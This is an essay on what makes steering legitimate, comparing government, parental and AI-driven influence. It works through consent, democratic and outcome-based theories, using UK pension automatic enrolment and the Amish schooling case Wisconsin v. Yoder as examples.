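# Government steering and AI steering: legitimacy, consent and who may set a society's direction

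## What steering is, and what would make it legitimate

Steering is the deliberate or systematic shaping of what people do, believe or can choose. Governments do it with laws and taxes, parents with rules and example, firms with prices, and technology companies with software that ranks what people see. Steering is legitimate when the steerer has a moral right to do it. Political philosophers have argued for centuries about where such a right could come from, mostly with the state in mind. Artificial intelligence (AI) widens the question because software now does some of the work of officials, editors and advisers, often under a private company's control.

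A 25-year-old deciding how much of her monthly wage to save may be subject to several influences. The law may oblige every employee to put 5 per cent into a pension. Her father has told her since childhood that debt is shameful. Her bank pays 4 per cent interest on one account and nothing on another. The recommender system on her phone, the software that picks which video comes next, shows her more clips about retiring at forty because she watches them to the end. All four influences may change her savings by the same amount, but only the law came from a process in which she had a vote, and only her father knows her. Possibly nobody at the video company has any view about her savings. The definition includes "systematic" alongside "deliberate" to cover cases like this, where software built to hold her attention also changes what she does with her money.

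### The means of steering

Seth Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) separates the tool a steerer uses from the way the tool acts on people. Lazar calls tools such as law, a parent's voice, market pressure and algorithms "means", and the ways they act "modalities". This report follows ordinary English, which is looser, and uses "means" for the ways of acting. Six of these cover most cases.

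Force bypasses the saver's agreement, as when the tax office takes the money. A threat leaves her the choice but attaches a penalty, such as a fine if she doesn't save. An incentive makes one option better, as the 4 per cent interest does. A default settles what happens if she does nothing, for instance by putting her in the pension scheme unless she fills in a form to leave. Removing an option takes the choice away, as with an account that has no withdrawal button until she turns sixty. Lazar calls the power to decide which options exist at all "pre-emptive power". Shaping her beliefs or desires changes how she sees the options before she chooses, for instance by making saving seem prudent or dull.

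Lazar thinks that any tool can in principle act in any of these ways, but that each tool suits some better than others. Legislators, for example, fine people, subsidise them and set defaults for them, and they also create options that would not exist without law, such as marriage. Law depends heavily on people choosing to comply, so legislators have to publish a change and give everyone time to adjust, whereas a company can change its software immediately, for one user, without telling her. Lazar's example of a removed option comes from Meta's virtual-reality world, Horizon. Meta coded a boundary around each avatar that nobody can cross, instead of making a rule against groping other users' avatars.

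Few people would want that option back, which is a reason not to rank the six from gentle to harsh. Removing an option may take away nothing of value, and a belief that someone planted twenty years ago can do more harm than a fine.

### Believing in a right and having one

The German sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that their rulers have a right to rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber traced this belief to tradition, to faith in a particular leader, or to trust in legality. He needed the concept because such belief holds a social order together more reliably than self-interest or habit. Surveys and experiments can measure this perceived legitimacy. Legitimacy without the adjective means the right itself, and a survey can't establish that anyone has that right.

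People can believe that power is legitimate when it isn't. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) illustrates this with Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which the public thought were upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Wells Fargo staff had opened accounts that customers never asked for, and the bank had no right to do this even while customers still trusted it. The parallel with government is a little loose, because a company's good name is not quite a right to rule. People can also wrongly believe that power is illegitimate. A government that won a fair election does not lose its right to govern because a false rumour of fraud convinces half the country.

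Stone and Mittelstadt expect beliefs about an institution's legitimacy to be especially unreliable where software makes or guides decisions about people. Users stop re-examining an institution they deal with every day, computation seems objective, and companies keep the software's workings secret. Stone and Mittelstadt still think perceived legitimacy is worth measuring, because a company or agency that loses it may have to change or stop.

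Some theorists reject such a clean split. The political theorist David Beetham holds that power is legitimate when its subjects' own standards would justify it, whether or not they believe in the people who hold it. This middle position is useful, and it gives the right answer about Wells Fargo, because the bank was violating its customers' own standards before any of them knew. It works less well when the steerer has shaped people's standards, and shaping beliefs is one of the six means of steering.

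### What, how and who

Lazar argues that power needs justification however it is used, because one person's having power over others counts against liberty, equality and collective self-determination. If A has power over B, B runs the risk that A will interfere wrongfully, and the two no longer stand as equals. If A also has power over C and D, the group is not deciding its own course. A good enough end can outweigh these objections, as in an emergency, but Lazar would rather answer them directly.

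Whether steering is legitimate depends on the answers to three questions, which Lazar (2022) calls "what", "how" and "who" in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*.

The "what" question is whether the power serves a justified end. The "how" question is about the way its holder uses it. Lazar thinks the holder should have no more power than the end requires, and the rules should be clear, public in advance and the same for like cases. Someone facing an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and defend themselves, and the people under the power, or their representatives, should be able to challenge its holders and ultimately replace them. The "who" question is whether these particular people have a right to the power. Where the power amounts to governing, Lazar thinks they have that right only if the community has authorised them through democratic procedures.

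The terms are easy to confuse because philosophers use "legitimacy" for different things. Lazar calls the answer to the "who" question "authority" and keeps "legitimacy" for the "how" question, because to him the word means "constrained by rules". He notes that most political philosophers say "legitimacy" where he says "authority". In the majority usage, which is easier to remember, legitimacy is the right to steer, and procedural legitimacy is steering in the right way.

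Lazar's best illustration of the difference is the Facebook Oversight Board, the panel Facebook set up to review its decisions about what users may post. He grants that the board's rulings are often reasonable and its procedure impeccable, but he thinks it lacks the right to govern because Facebook alone decided to create it. It seems fine for a company to appoint whomever it likes to run its own small hobby forum, and Lazar's standards are looser when little is at stake. His verdict on the board therefore depends on a further claim, that Facebook is more like a town than a club.

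### The friend who is better with money

A good answer to "what" and "how" does not settle "who". Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of someone with an excellent record as an investor who cares about a friend and would handle the friend's money carefully and fairly. The friend chases risky investments and spends on impulse. The investor would plainly make better decisions about the friend's finances than the friend does, but this gives the investor no right to make them. Similarly, being good at picking the fastest supermarket queue does not entitle anyone to choose queues for other people.

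A steerer can be competent, well-meaning and procedurally fair and still have no right to steer. A particular act of steering can also be justified even though the steerer has no such right. The apartheid regime in South Africa had no right to rule, but preventing murder was reason enough for it to enforce the law against murder, and doing so did not make the regime legitimate. Similarly, someone who grabs a friend's phone to stop a transfer to a swindler may well have acted rightly, but does not gain the right to manage the friend's money.

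This matters for AI because people often defend automated systems as accurate, fair and efficient. If those virtues gave a system the right to steer, any system would have that right just by being good enough.

Outcome-based theorists do not accept that the example carries over to politics. Arneson (2003), in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, holds that when democracy is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. On that view, the right to rule depends on nothing else, so the friend's case cannot reveal a missing condition. Christopher Wellman's theory gives a reason to treat the two cases differently. Wellman justifies the state's coercion of each person by its benefits to others, who could not escape the dangers of life without a state in any other way. The friend's bad investments, as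 Stone and Mittelstadt describe them, endanger nobody else. An outcome theorist can add that generally allowing confident people to take over their friends' bank accounts would turn out horribly, and that running one's own life is itself a large part of a good outcome. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who ties authority to how well it serves the people under it, answers a related complaint, that such theories confuse knowing best with having a right to rule. Raz replies that the complaint shows at most that knowing best is not enough for a right to rule, though it may still be necessary.

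These replies have some force. The example refutes the crude view that whoever decides better may decide, but a careful outcome theorist never held that view. If the friend's spending hurt other people, say by leaving children without food, somebody should probably step in. Even so, most people would expect the investor to apply to a court, and would be alarmed if the investor simply took over the money. Arneson can explain the need for a court by its good results, since self-appointed guardians are dangerous. Stone and Mittelstadt would say that someone entitled to appoint a guardian must do so. The two explanations lead to different conclusions only when a self-appointed guardian is known to be safe and wise, and such cases are hard to find in practice.

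### The accounts and the five questions

Several rival theories say where a right to steer comes from:

- Consent theory: the people under the power gave it, voluntarily and knowing what they were agreeing to.
- Democratic authority: it comes from a procedure that gives each member of the community an equal say.
- Public reason: basic rules need a justification in terms that all reasonable citizens can accept.
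- The service conception, which is Raz's: an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have.
- Non-domination: nobody should live under another's uncontrolled power to interfere, even if the other never uses it.
- Outcome-based accounts: the right goes with the best results or, in a close relative, with those who know best.

There is no need to pick a winner in advance. Stone and Mittelstadt expect different kinds of power to need different grounds, with consent sufficing for some automated decisions and democratic authorisation necessary for others. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, measured the way societies now govern AI, and govern with it, against Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick. They found it wanting by all five standards, and none of the five theories complete. (Their "subjective legitimacy" slides between what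 citizens believe and what is in fact justified, so the finding is partly about each.)

What can be fixed in advance is a set of questions to put to any steerer, human or machine:

1. Who sets the goal, and who authorised them to set it?
2. By what means do they steer?
3. Can people see it?
4. Can they refuse?
5. Can they contest decisions and replace the steerer?

The British politician Tony Benn proposed a similar list in his 2001 farewell speech to the House of Commons (quoted in Common Dreams, 2014). He suggested asking any powerful person what power they had, where they got it, in whose interests they used it, to whom they answered, and "how can we get rid of you?" Benn imagined putting these questions to the person directly, but someone steered by a default or a ranking may not know there is anyone to ask. Separate questions are therefore needed about whether people can see the steering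 and whether they can refuse it.

For steering to be legitimate, people must be able to see the steerer's credentials as well as the steering itself. Lazar imagines a town that appoints a hundred litter constables by secret computer lottery and keeps no record, so none of them can prove the appointment. Lazar concludes that the town has given them no authority. Whether people can refuse steering is harder to judge than it looks, because a person can leave a service and still live with its effects. MacInnes, in *Algorithms and the justification of power*, reports Lazar's point that people who stay off Twitter still have to live in whatever society it helps to produce.

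None of the five questions is about whether the goal is good. A good goal bears on whether the steering is justified, but the investor's good goal did not make the steering legitimate. The same case can also do well on one question and badly on another. Our saver cannot refuse the pension law, but she can help vote out the government behind it. She can delete the video app whenever she likes, but she has no say in who runs the company.

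One way to see what is special about AI is to ask whether our judgment would change if a human office did what the AI does, or the reverse. American courts have used a program called COMPAS in deciding whom to hold before trial, and its maker, Northpointe, keeps the method secret. If a thousand Northpointe clerks scored defendants from a secret manual instead, a defendant would still object that an unelected private firm is influencing the decision by a method outsiders can't inspect. Much of the complaint is therefore about who holds the power, but some of it is specific to software. Clerks differ from one another, and they quit or talk to reporters. Lazar points out that with COMPAS, one instruction from the chief executive to the engineers to use a different definition of fairness could change decisions across dozens of jurisdictions.

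Suppose an official already has the right to make a decision, and the agency hands the work to a program. Stone and Mittelstadt say that a new party, or a new kind of power, creates a new relationship that needs its own authorisation. They cite the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich for the opposite view, that AI creates no new demand for authorisation where the system was already coercive. Much depends on whether the program's makers get to settle anything the law had left open. The program may also settle such questions. Lazar counts an AI system as exercising power itself when its decisions materially affect people in ways that neither its designers nor its users could foresee and control. He does not think this makes the system morally responsible, and the people who built and deployed it still exercise power through it.

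## The state: automatic enrolment in a workplace pension

Since 2012 British employers have had to put most of their staff into a pension scheme and pay into it. Staff can leave, but those who do nothing stay in, and about nine in ten do stay. States steer people in much harsher ways, such as conscription. Pension enrolment is a useful case because the means are mild, the aim is sensible and the rules are public, which leaves little to question except what gives Parliament the right to do it.

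### From the statute to the payslip

The Pensions Commission, which ministers had appointed in 2002, proposed automatic enrolment in 2005. The Pensions Policy Institute's *PPI initial response to Pensions Commission* (2006) described general agreement that automatic enrolment might overcome people's inertia without the problems of compulsory saving. The government published two White Papers in 2006, and the resulting bill became law on 26 November 2008, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' notes to the *Pensions Act 2008* (2008). The duty to enrol workers applied to the largest employers from October 2012 and to the last ones from February 2018.

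The *Pensions Act 2008* covers employees aged from 22 to state pension age who earn more than £10,000 a year from one employer. The Pensions Regulator's *Opting out*, a guide for employers, describes an invented employee, Emily, who is 25 and starts a job on 7 January at £31,000 a year. Her employer sends her details to a pension scheme that day, confirms on 14 January that she is a member, and gives her a letter about it on 16 January. She then has one month to opt out. If she does, the law treats her as never having joined, and the employer must refund whatever it has taken from her wages.

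The minimum contribution is 8 per cent of earnings between £6,240 and £50,270, and the employer must pay at least 3 percentage points of this. For Emily the total comes to about £1,980 a year, of which her employer pays at least £743. The rest comes from her wages and tax relief.

Several rules protect her choice from her employer, who would save money if she left. She normally has to get the opt-out form from the pension scheme, because a form from her employer might feel like pressure. The form must tell her that her employer cannot ask or force her to opt out. Other rules favour staying. She can't opt out before she has joined, and if she leaves, her employer will normally enrol her again after about three years. She can also stop paying in after the first month, but she may then be unable to withdraw what she has already saved until her late fifties.

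Parliament therefore steers in several ways at once. It threatens employers with penalties, makes enrolment the default for employees, and uses the employer's contribution as an incentive to stay enrolled.

### What happened to saving

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Workplace pension participation and savings trends of eligible employees* (2023) shows that participation among eligible employees was falling before the reform, from 58 per cent in 2009 to 55 per cent in 2012, and had risen to 88 per cent by 2022. Nearly all the growth was in the private sector, and participation rose most among young people. Among private-sector employees aged 22 to 29, it went from 24 to 84 per cent. Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher* reported that overall participation had reached 90 per cent, or 22.6 million people, by 2025. Between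 11 and 12 per cent of new savers were opting out, up from 8 to 10 per cent in the previous couple of years.

The default probably caused most of the rise in participation, although these figures don't isolate its effect, because the law also made employers contribute. Employees who earn between £6,240 and £10,000, or who are too young or too old for automatic enrolment, receive the same compulsory employer contribution if they ask to join. Only 35 per cent of employees outside the automatic rules were saving in 2022, according to the Department for Work and Pensions, even though some employers enrol such staff anyway. These employees are also poorer on average, which might explain part of the gap. But the department's *Workplace pension participation and savings trends of eligible employees* (2025) reports a clear step in participation at exactly £10,000, which lower incomes can't easily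 explain. Participation among the self-employed, whom the law doesn't cover, was 18 per cent in 2012/13 and 17 per cent in 2021/22.

It is less certain that everyone benefited. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Automatic enrolment* points out that a pension contribution is money that a poor worker can't spend now. Employers also tend to recover their contributions over time by paying lower wages, so part of Emily's incentive probably comes out of her future pay rises. Opting out may well be better for someone who is behind on the rent.

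### Did anybody agree to this?

The most familiar argument for Parliament's right is that the people it governs have consented. John Locke gave the classic version in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He held that people are by nature free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it, and parents can't agree on behalf of their children. A person who consents expressly, by a promise or oath, becomes a permanent member of the political community. Few people do this, so Locke added tacit consent, which anyone gives by owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or merely travelling on its highways. Tacit consent commits them to obey the country's laws for as long as they stay.

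David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and stays only because he would drown if he jumped into the sea. Nobody would infer from this that the man has accepted the captain's authority. Hume also doubted that consent could explain the duty to obey a government even where people had given it. He argued that we should keep our promises because society could not survive otherwise, and that this is already a reason to obey the government, whether or not we have promised to.

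A. John Simmons, a philosopher sympathetic to Locke, explained in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) when silence counts as consent. Suppose a company chairman proposes moving a meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections. The directors who say nothing have agreed. They knew the chairman was asking, they had a definite time in which to object, and they knew when it was over. Objecting was also easy and would have done them little harm. If the chairman had asked objectors to signal by cutting off an arm, their silence would not have counted as consent. Living in a country falls far short of these conditions. Nobody asks residents whether they consent, there is no set period for objections, and the only way to refuse is to emigrate.

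Emily's opt-out month does much better, because she has a letter, a deadline, a simple form and a full refund. If she reads the letter, thinks about it and stays in, she has agreed to save. If she never opens it, she doesn't know that anyone is asking, so Simmons's first condition fails. The policy works largely because many people are like this. *Pensions 2050* (2026), by the Second Pensions Commission, which the government set up to review the system, credits the low opt-out rates to the policy being "inertia-based". The *Pensions Act 2008* doesn't rely on her silence either. For personal pensions, it lets ministers make regulations that "deem an agreement to exist" between the worker and the provider, which would be unnecessary if the two had actually agreed.

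Even a saver who reads all the paperwork has agreed only to the pension. She hasn't agreed to let Parliament decide what happens when she does nothing, and she can't opt out of that decision. Her employer can't opt out at all. Consent could therefore justify the saving in many cases, but not the law on automatic enrolment.

### What people would have agreed to

Some philosophers instead appeal to what people would accept if asked properly. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* sets out several versions of this idea. In John Christman's version, a political principle is legitimate only if reasonable citizens would not feel understandably alienated from it after reflecting on their values and where those values came from. John Rawls's version, public reason, is better discussed with the rules that companies write for AI models. Hypothetical consent has obvious appeal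 in medicine, where a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would surely have agreed.

Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, when I didn't know it was valuable, that doesn't entitle you to buy it at that price on Wednesday. The surgeon can rely on hypothetical consent because the patient can't answer. If the patient is awake and refuses, the surgeon has to stop, however reasonable it would have been to agree.

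Working out what savers would have agreed to is also harder than the 90 per cent figure suggests. In 2012, under the old default, three-quarters of young private-sector employees were outside a workplace pension. In 2022, under the new one, more than four-fifths were inside one. Most were where the default put them in both years, so their staying there is weak evidence of what they wanted. Evidence from people who had to make a choice is more helpful. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues (2009) studied an American firm that required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to ask to join, which suggests that many non-savers want to save but never get round to it. This is decent evidence that the British default benefits savers, but inferring that Emily would have agreed to it is not the same as having her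 permission.

### Doing one's share

H. L. A. Hart, and later Rawls, proposed a principle of fair play under which people can have obligations they never agreed to. When people restrict their freedom to make a cooperative scheme work, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. Someone who rides the bus for years on other passengers' fares should pay too, even without having promised to.

Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an imagined case. Your neighbours find a public-address system and decide to broadcast entertainment, with each of 365 adults running it for one day. They put your name on the list without asking you. For 138 days you hear music, news and funny stories through your window, and you sometimes enjoy them. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up your day when your turn comes, and that people can't create a debt by giving you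 something and then demanding payment.

Simmons drew a narrower lesson, which seems right. The neighbour who hears the music has only received a benefit, but someone who goes out of their way to get it, knowing that others are giving their time to provide it, has accepted it and may well owe something. Most of what a state provides, such as defence or clean air, reaches people whether they want it or not, so Simmons concluded that fair play binds few citizens. George Klosko replied that some goods are so important that everyone can be presumed to want them, and that street entertainment is a poor comparison for protection from invasion.

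Klosko's reply is much weaker for a workplace pension than for defence, because the money in Emily's pension is her own and other savers lose nothing if she opts out. The best fair-play argument is that people who can afford to save owe it to taxpayers to do so, because taxes pay for means-tested help in retirement. The Second Pensions Commission reports a poverty rate after housing costs of 33 per cent among pensioners without any private pension, against 9 per cent among those with one. But Parliament is unlikely to have believed that people had such a duty, since it let everyone opt out freely.

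### An equal say

People who live together need some common rules and will disagree about them, even if everyone is sincere and well informed. To judge whether a collective decision has authority, democratic theorists ask whether anyone who overrides it can still be treating the others as equals, not whether each person has agreed to it.

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that everybody's judgement leans towards the interests and experiences they know best. If one person's judgement settles matters for all, the others have good reason to think their interests count for less. An equal vote treats people as equals in a way they can all see. An employer who ignores the pension law because he thinks pensions are a waste of money puts his own judgement above that of everyone else who had a vote. He wrongs them by doing this, even if he never promised to obey the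 law.

Niko Kolodny, in "Rule Over None II" (2014), puts more weight on the relation between ruler and ruled. A servant is still subordinate to a master who is kind and sensible. If each citizen has the same opportunity to influence political decisions, no citizen is subordinate to another individual. Daniel Viehoff, in "Democratic Equality and Political Authority" (2014), compares citizens with friends or couples who want to live as equals. When they disagree about where to live, neither should win by having more money or a stronger will. They need a way of deciding that excludes such advantages, and a partner who ignores the result is relying on them again.

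These arguments explain how a law could bind someone who never consented to it, because our duty to treat other people as equals doesn't depend on our consent. They fit the pension law fairly well, though not perfectly. Labour formed the government that proposed the Act after winning about 35 per cent of the vote in 2005, and a woman who turns 25 in 2026 was seven when Parliament passed it. But she now has an equal share in the power to keep, change or repeal it. That power is real, since a different government took office in 2010, before any employer had enrolled anyone under the Act, and Parliament amended the rules in 2011 instead of scrapping them.

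A group that always loses is a harder problem. If the same 20 per cent are outvoted on language, schools, land and taxes for fifty years, telling them they have an equal vote is close to an insult. Christiano accepts this and holds that a democratic majority loses its authority over a minority that has almost no chance of getting its way on anything. Philip Pettit's test, which *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* describes, is whether people who lose a vote can put it down to bad luck, as they can if they win other votes, rather than to a system arranged so that people like them lose.

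Low-paid workers could end up in this position over pensions. The Institute for Fiscal Studies modelled an increase in the minimum contribution to 12 per cent. If it applied from the first pound of pay, and employers passed on their whole cost through lower wages, the lowest-earning third would lose 4 per cent of their take-home pay. A majority of better-off voters might think the increase wise. The right to opt out protects those who disagree much better than another chance to vote would. It would take a long run of such defeats, across wages, housing and benefits, to make the low-paid a persistent minority.

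Critics also point out that a single vote has practically no effect. Emily will almost certainly never decide an election, so saying she helped make the pension law seems like flattery. Kolodny answers that the value of her vote lies in how it compares with other people's. It is one among tens of millions, but nobody else has more than one. But tossing a coin would also give nobody more say than anybody else. Christiano can explain that a coin toss is worse because it ignores what people think, while an election gives each of them a chance to argue and be heard. Both philosophers' arguments require people to have roughly equal influence in practice, however, and a pension company with a lobbying department has more than Emily does, so the arguments only partly support actual parliaments.

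### Perhaps nobody has the right

Simmons concluded that existing states have no general right to their citizens' obedience, because the arguments from consent and fair play fail. This position is called philosophical anarchism, though he doesn't recommend ignoring the law or overthrowing the government. Murder is wrong whatever Parliament says, and a state can do a great deal of good. Simmons denies only that a state's usefulness gives it a right to rule, just as the investor's skill gave no right to manage the friend's money.

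Michael Huemer makes the point more aggressively in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013). In his example, you start catching vandals in your village and locking them in your basement. A few weeks later you go from door to door asking for payment, and you threaten to lock up anyone who refuses. The neighbours would call this kidnapping and extortion, even if crime had fallen. Huemer asks what gives the state a right to do this that you lack. He doesn't think a vote is enough, since you wouldn't be obliged to pay for all the drinks in a bar just because your friends voted that you should.

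A democrat can reply that the friends don't need a common decision, since each can pay for their own drinks, whereas people who share a territory can't each have their own courts and property law. This is a good answer about courts but a weaker one about pensions, because employers could have gone on setting their own defaults, as they did before 2012. The state mainly adds pressure on employers, and on Huemer's view an official who threatens to fine a café owner for not enrolling the waiters needs the same justification as a private citizen who makes that threat.

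Philosophical anarchism is hard to refute, but its defenders don't always stress that it gives a government no better claim to steer people than a company that steers them in the same way. If no state has a right to rule, we have to judge each act of steering by what it does. Automatic enrolment might do quite well by that test. Most people, though, think it matters whether Parliament or a company made the rule, and the equal-say argument best explains why. That argument gives Parliament a decent claim to make the rule, with the exceptions for persistent minorities and unequal influence.

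### Is a default a trick?

A state can have the right to make a decision and still carry it out by a method it shouldn't use. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended defaults in *Nudge* (2008). They define a nudge as something that changes what people predictably do without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. By this definition, choosing between an opt-in and an opt-out scheme is a nudge, but requiring employers to contribute is not. Thaler and Sunstein argue that no arrangement is neutral. Something has to happen to employees who don't fill in a form, and leaving them without a pension is a default too. Since somebody must choose the default, they say, it is better to choose the one that would make people better off by their own standards and to keep it easy to opt out.

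Critics accept that defaults are unavoidable but object to choosing one to exploit a weakness in people's reasoning. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that when officials use such flaws to get a result, people have less control over what they do, even with every option still open. The pension default works on people who aren't thinking about pensions, whereas a fine at least gives them a reason to consider. Luc Bovens had argued in 2009 that some nudges seem to work best when people are unaware of them, which would give a government a motive to keep quiet about them.

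One way to test Bovens's worry is to tell people about the nudge and see whether it still works. George Loewenstein and colleagues tried this in 2015 with forms on which people state what medical care they would want at the end of life. The default on each form was either prolonging life or relieving pain. Telling people about the default, and that other participants had a different one, weakened its effect only slightly. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) found in a laboratory experiment that a default donation to climate protection still raised giving when they disclosed its likely influence and purpose. The British pension scheme is a much larger example, though not a controlled one. Ministers announced what they were doing, every new member gets a letter, and nine in ten stay enrolled.

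This is good evidence that automatic enrolment doesn't depend on secrecy, and it answers most of the charge of manipulation. But it doesn't show that savers approve. People who ignore a default can also ignore the letter about it, and the test gives the same result whether they approve of the default or ignored the letter. A fairer test would look at people who certainly understood the letter.

The default contribution determines what happens if savers do nothing, and it can also shape their beliefs about how much they need to save. The Second Pensions Commission says the legal minimum of 8 per cent has become "more of a norm than a minimum", and a third of eligible private-sector employees have contributions set only by that minimum. Some of them may reasonably suppose that the government has worked out how much they need. The commission thinks the minimum is too little for many of them,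 and counts 15 million people of working age who are saving less than they will need to avoid a sharp fall in income. A letter about opting out doesn't deal with this problem, and an honest one would also say that 8 per cent may not be enough.

### The same default from a pension provider's AI

Suppose Parliament had never passed the Act. A large pension provider runs an AI system that tests different ways of enrolling its clients' employees and selects one: everyone is enrolled at 8 per cent, with a month to opt out and re-enrolment every three years. Employers connect the system to their payrolls. Emily gets the same letter on 16 January, and the same amount is deducted from her wages.

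She can see the steering and refuse it as before. (A system that adjusted the default to each employee's habits would raise a different issue, which social media raises more sharply.) But the steering is no longer authorised, because nobody Emily can vote for set the goal. The provider also has a financial interest in her enrolment, since it charges for managing the money. Over a working life those charges can come to almost as much as the employer's contributions, according to the Second Pensions Commission. Nor does the provider have the power to treat her as having agreed. British employment law generally forbids an employer to take money from wages unless a statute or the worker's own contract or written agreement allows it, so without the Act somebody would have to get Emily to agree.

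An employer could do that by writing the pension into her contract. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that much private power is already legitimate because companies use it under laws made by a legitimate government. If only one employer among many used the AI's default, and told her so before she took the job, her contract would probably be enough. But if one provider's system set the default for 22 million people, she couldn't avoid it by refusing the job, so accepting the job would no more show consent than staying aboard Hume's ship. Stone and Mittelstadt find that automated systems often fail a consent standard because people can neither see how they work nor easily avoid them.

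Emily would have the same complaint if the provider's directors had picked 8 per cent themselves, without an AI. Her complaint would mostly disappear if Parliament asked an AI to recommend a figure and ministers then defended it and put it to a vote. The AI matters more when someone wants to change the figure, because the provider could use it to move everyone from 8 to 12 per cent in time for that week's payroll. By contrast, the Second Pensions Commission has said that any new contribution rates would not come in during the current parliament, and that employers would need notice and gradual steps. Voters will therefore have an election in which to object.

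## The family: Amish parents and compulsory schooling

Parents steer their children for years without their consent, and hardly anyone objects. Children can't vote either, so neither consent nor an equal say explains why a mother may send a six-year-old to bed. It is harder to say who may steer a teenager, particularly when her parents and the state want different things for her, as they did in Green County, Wisconsin, in the late 1960s.

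### Three fathers and a five-dollar fine

Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy took their children out of school after the eighth grade. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were 15, and Vernon Yutzy was 14. Wisconsin required children to attend until 16, so the county court convicted the three fathers and fined them $5 each.

Yoder and Miller belonged to the Old Order Amish, a Christian community whose members live by farming and do without cars, telephones and television. Yutzy belonged to a related church. The Amish accepted eight years of school, because children need to read the Bible and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school, which they thought taught competition and worldly success. It also took children away from the community at the age when they should be learning farm work and preparing for baptism, which the Amish choose for themselves in late adolescence. Before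 the trial, the fathers' lawyer proposed Pennsylvania's arrangement, in which Amish teenagers spent three hours a week at an Amish vocational school and otherwise worked at home. Wisconsin's superintendent refused, because this was not "substantially equivalent" to ordinary schooling.

The fathers won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six of the seven justices who took part, held that the Constitution's protection of religion prevented Wisconsin from making these parents send their children to high school. He agreed that a state may generally require schooling to prepare citizens and make people self-reliant. But Wisconsin had to show what one or two extra years would add for Amish children, and Burger thought it hadn't. None of the Green County Amish was unemployed or known to have committed a crime or taken public assistance.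 Under the ruling, parents could still lose if their decisions endangered a child's health or safety or were likely to burden society, and Burger doubted that many other groups could make such a strong case.

Frieda was the only one of the three children to testify, and she said her religion was her only reason for leaving school. Burger thought the children's wishes were not at issue, since Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents and claimed the power to do so whatever the children wanted. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, accepting the result for Frieda's father but calling for new hearings for the other two children. He argued that either of them might want to be a pianist or an oceanographer, and that an exemption granted without asking them would impose their parents' religion on them. Douglas added that much younger children testify in custody cases, and that it would be feasible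 to ask every school-age Amish child in Wisconsin, since a 1968 survey had found only 256.

Douglas was right that somebody should have asked the children. A hearing takes little effort, and it would reveal a child who badly wanted to go to school. But a child's answer would not amount to consent. Frieda answered after fifteen years of Amish upbringing, in a court where her father was the defendant.

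Siding with the state would not have left the children free to choose either. Burger pointed out that two more years of compulsory schooling would largely decide a child's religious future. Both sides wanted to remove an option, and both would shape the child's beliefs. Voters had authorised the legislature, but Frieda was too young to vote, and nobody had authorised her parents. She could see that she wasn't at school, but she would have found it much harder to see how her upbringing had formed her wishes. A court can overrule parents and voters can replace a legislature, but she could do neither herself.

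### A father is not a king

If parents may rule without consent, perhaps governments may too. Robert Filmer defended the English monarchy this way in *Patriarcha*, which he wrote around 1640. He argued that God made Adam lord over his children and their descendants. This authority passed to Adam's heirs, and kings either are the heirs of the first fathers or count as such. Subjects therefore owe a king the obedience that children owe a father, even if he gained the throne by election or by force. Filmer accepted the odd result that a child who inherits a crown has a father's right over "a grey-headed multitude". He also held that a father governs by his own will and that his children have no legal remedy if he governs unjustly, although the law of nature binds him to do his best for them.

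John Locke made fun of this "domineering phantom, called the fatherhood" in his *First Treatise of Government*, and answered it more fully in *Of Paternal Power*, a chapter of the *Second Treatise*. He points out that the commandment Filmer relied on tells children to honour their mother as well, which weakens it as a defence of one man's rule. More importantly, he argues that parents have power over their children because they need it to carry out their duty to look after them until they can reason for themselves. A man doesn't gain this power merely by fathering a child. A father who abandons his child loses it, and a foster-father who takes over the care acquires it. The power doesn't extend to the child's life or property, and it ends when the child can understand the law and live within it, which English law presumed at 21.

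Locke tests this with the case of a king who dies just as his heir is born. The baby is now sovereign, yet he must obey his mother, his nurse and his tutors for years, and nobody thinks this makes him any less sovereign. Locke says an ordinary son is old enough to be free at the age when his king would be old enough to govern.

One reason for authority without consent is that small children can't make certain decisions, someone has to make them, and the people responsible for the children may do so for the children's sake. Some such reason is necessary because the same relationship between adults would, as *Special Agents* points out, count as paternalistic oppression.

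Locke's account of parental power supports the Wisconsin fathers less than one might expect. Burger rested the decision on the parents' own freedom of religion, whereas Locke calls the power to bring up a child more a privilege of the child than a right of the parent. On Locke's account, the Court should have asked mainly what Frieda, Barbara and Vernon needed. It should also have given considerable weight to their own views, since they were close to the age at which Locke thinks parental power ends.

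### Keeping the future open

In a 1980 essay that discusses the Amish case, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a limit on what parents may do. Adults have rights that small children can't use, such as the right to choose a religion. As Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), Feinberg thought that others must hold these rights in trust for the child, and that they can violate them before the child is able to use them. For example, someone who cut off a two-month-old's legs would already be violating her right to walk down the street later. Feinberg called these rights together the child's right to an open future, and at one point he wrote that education should give her "as many open opportunities as possible".

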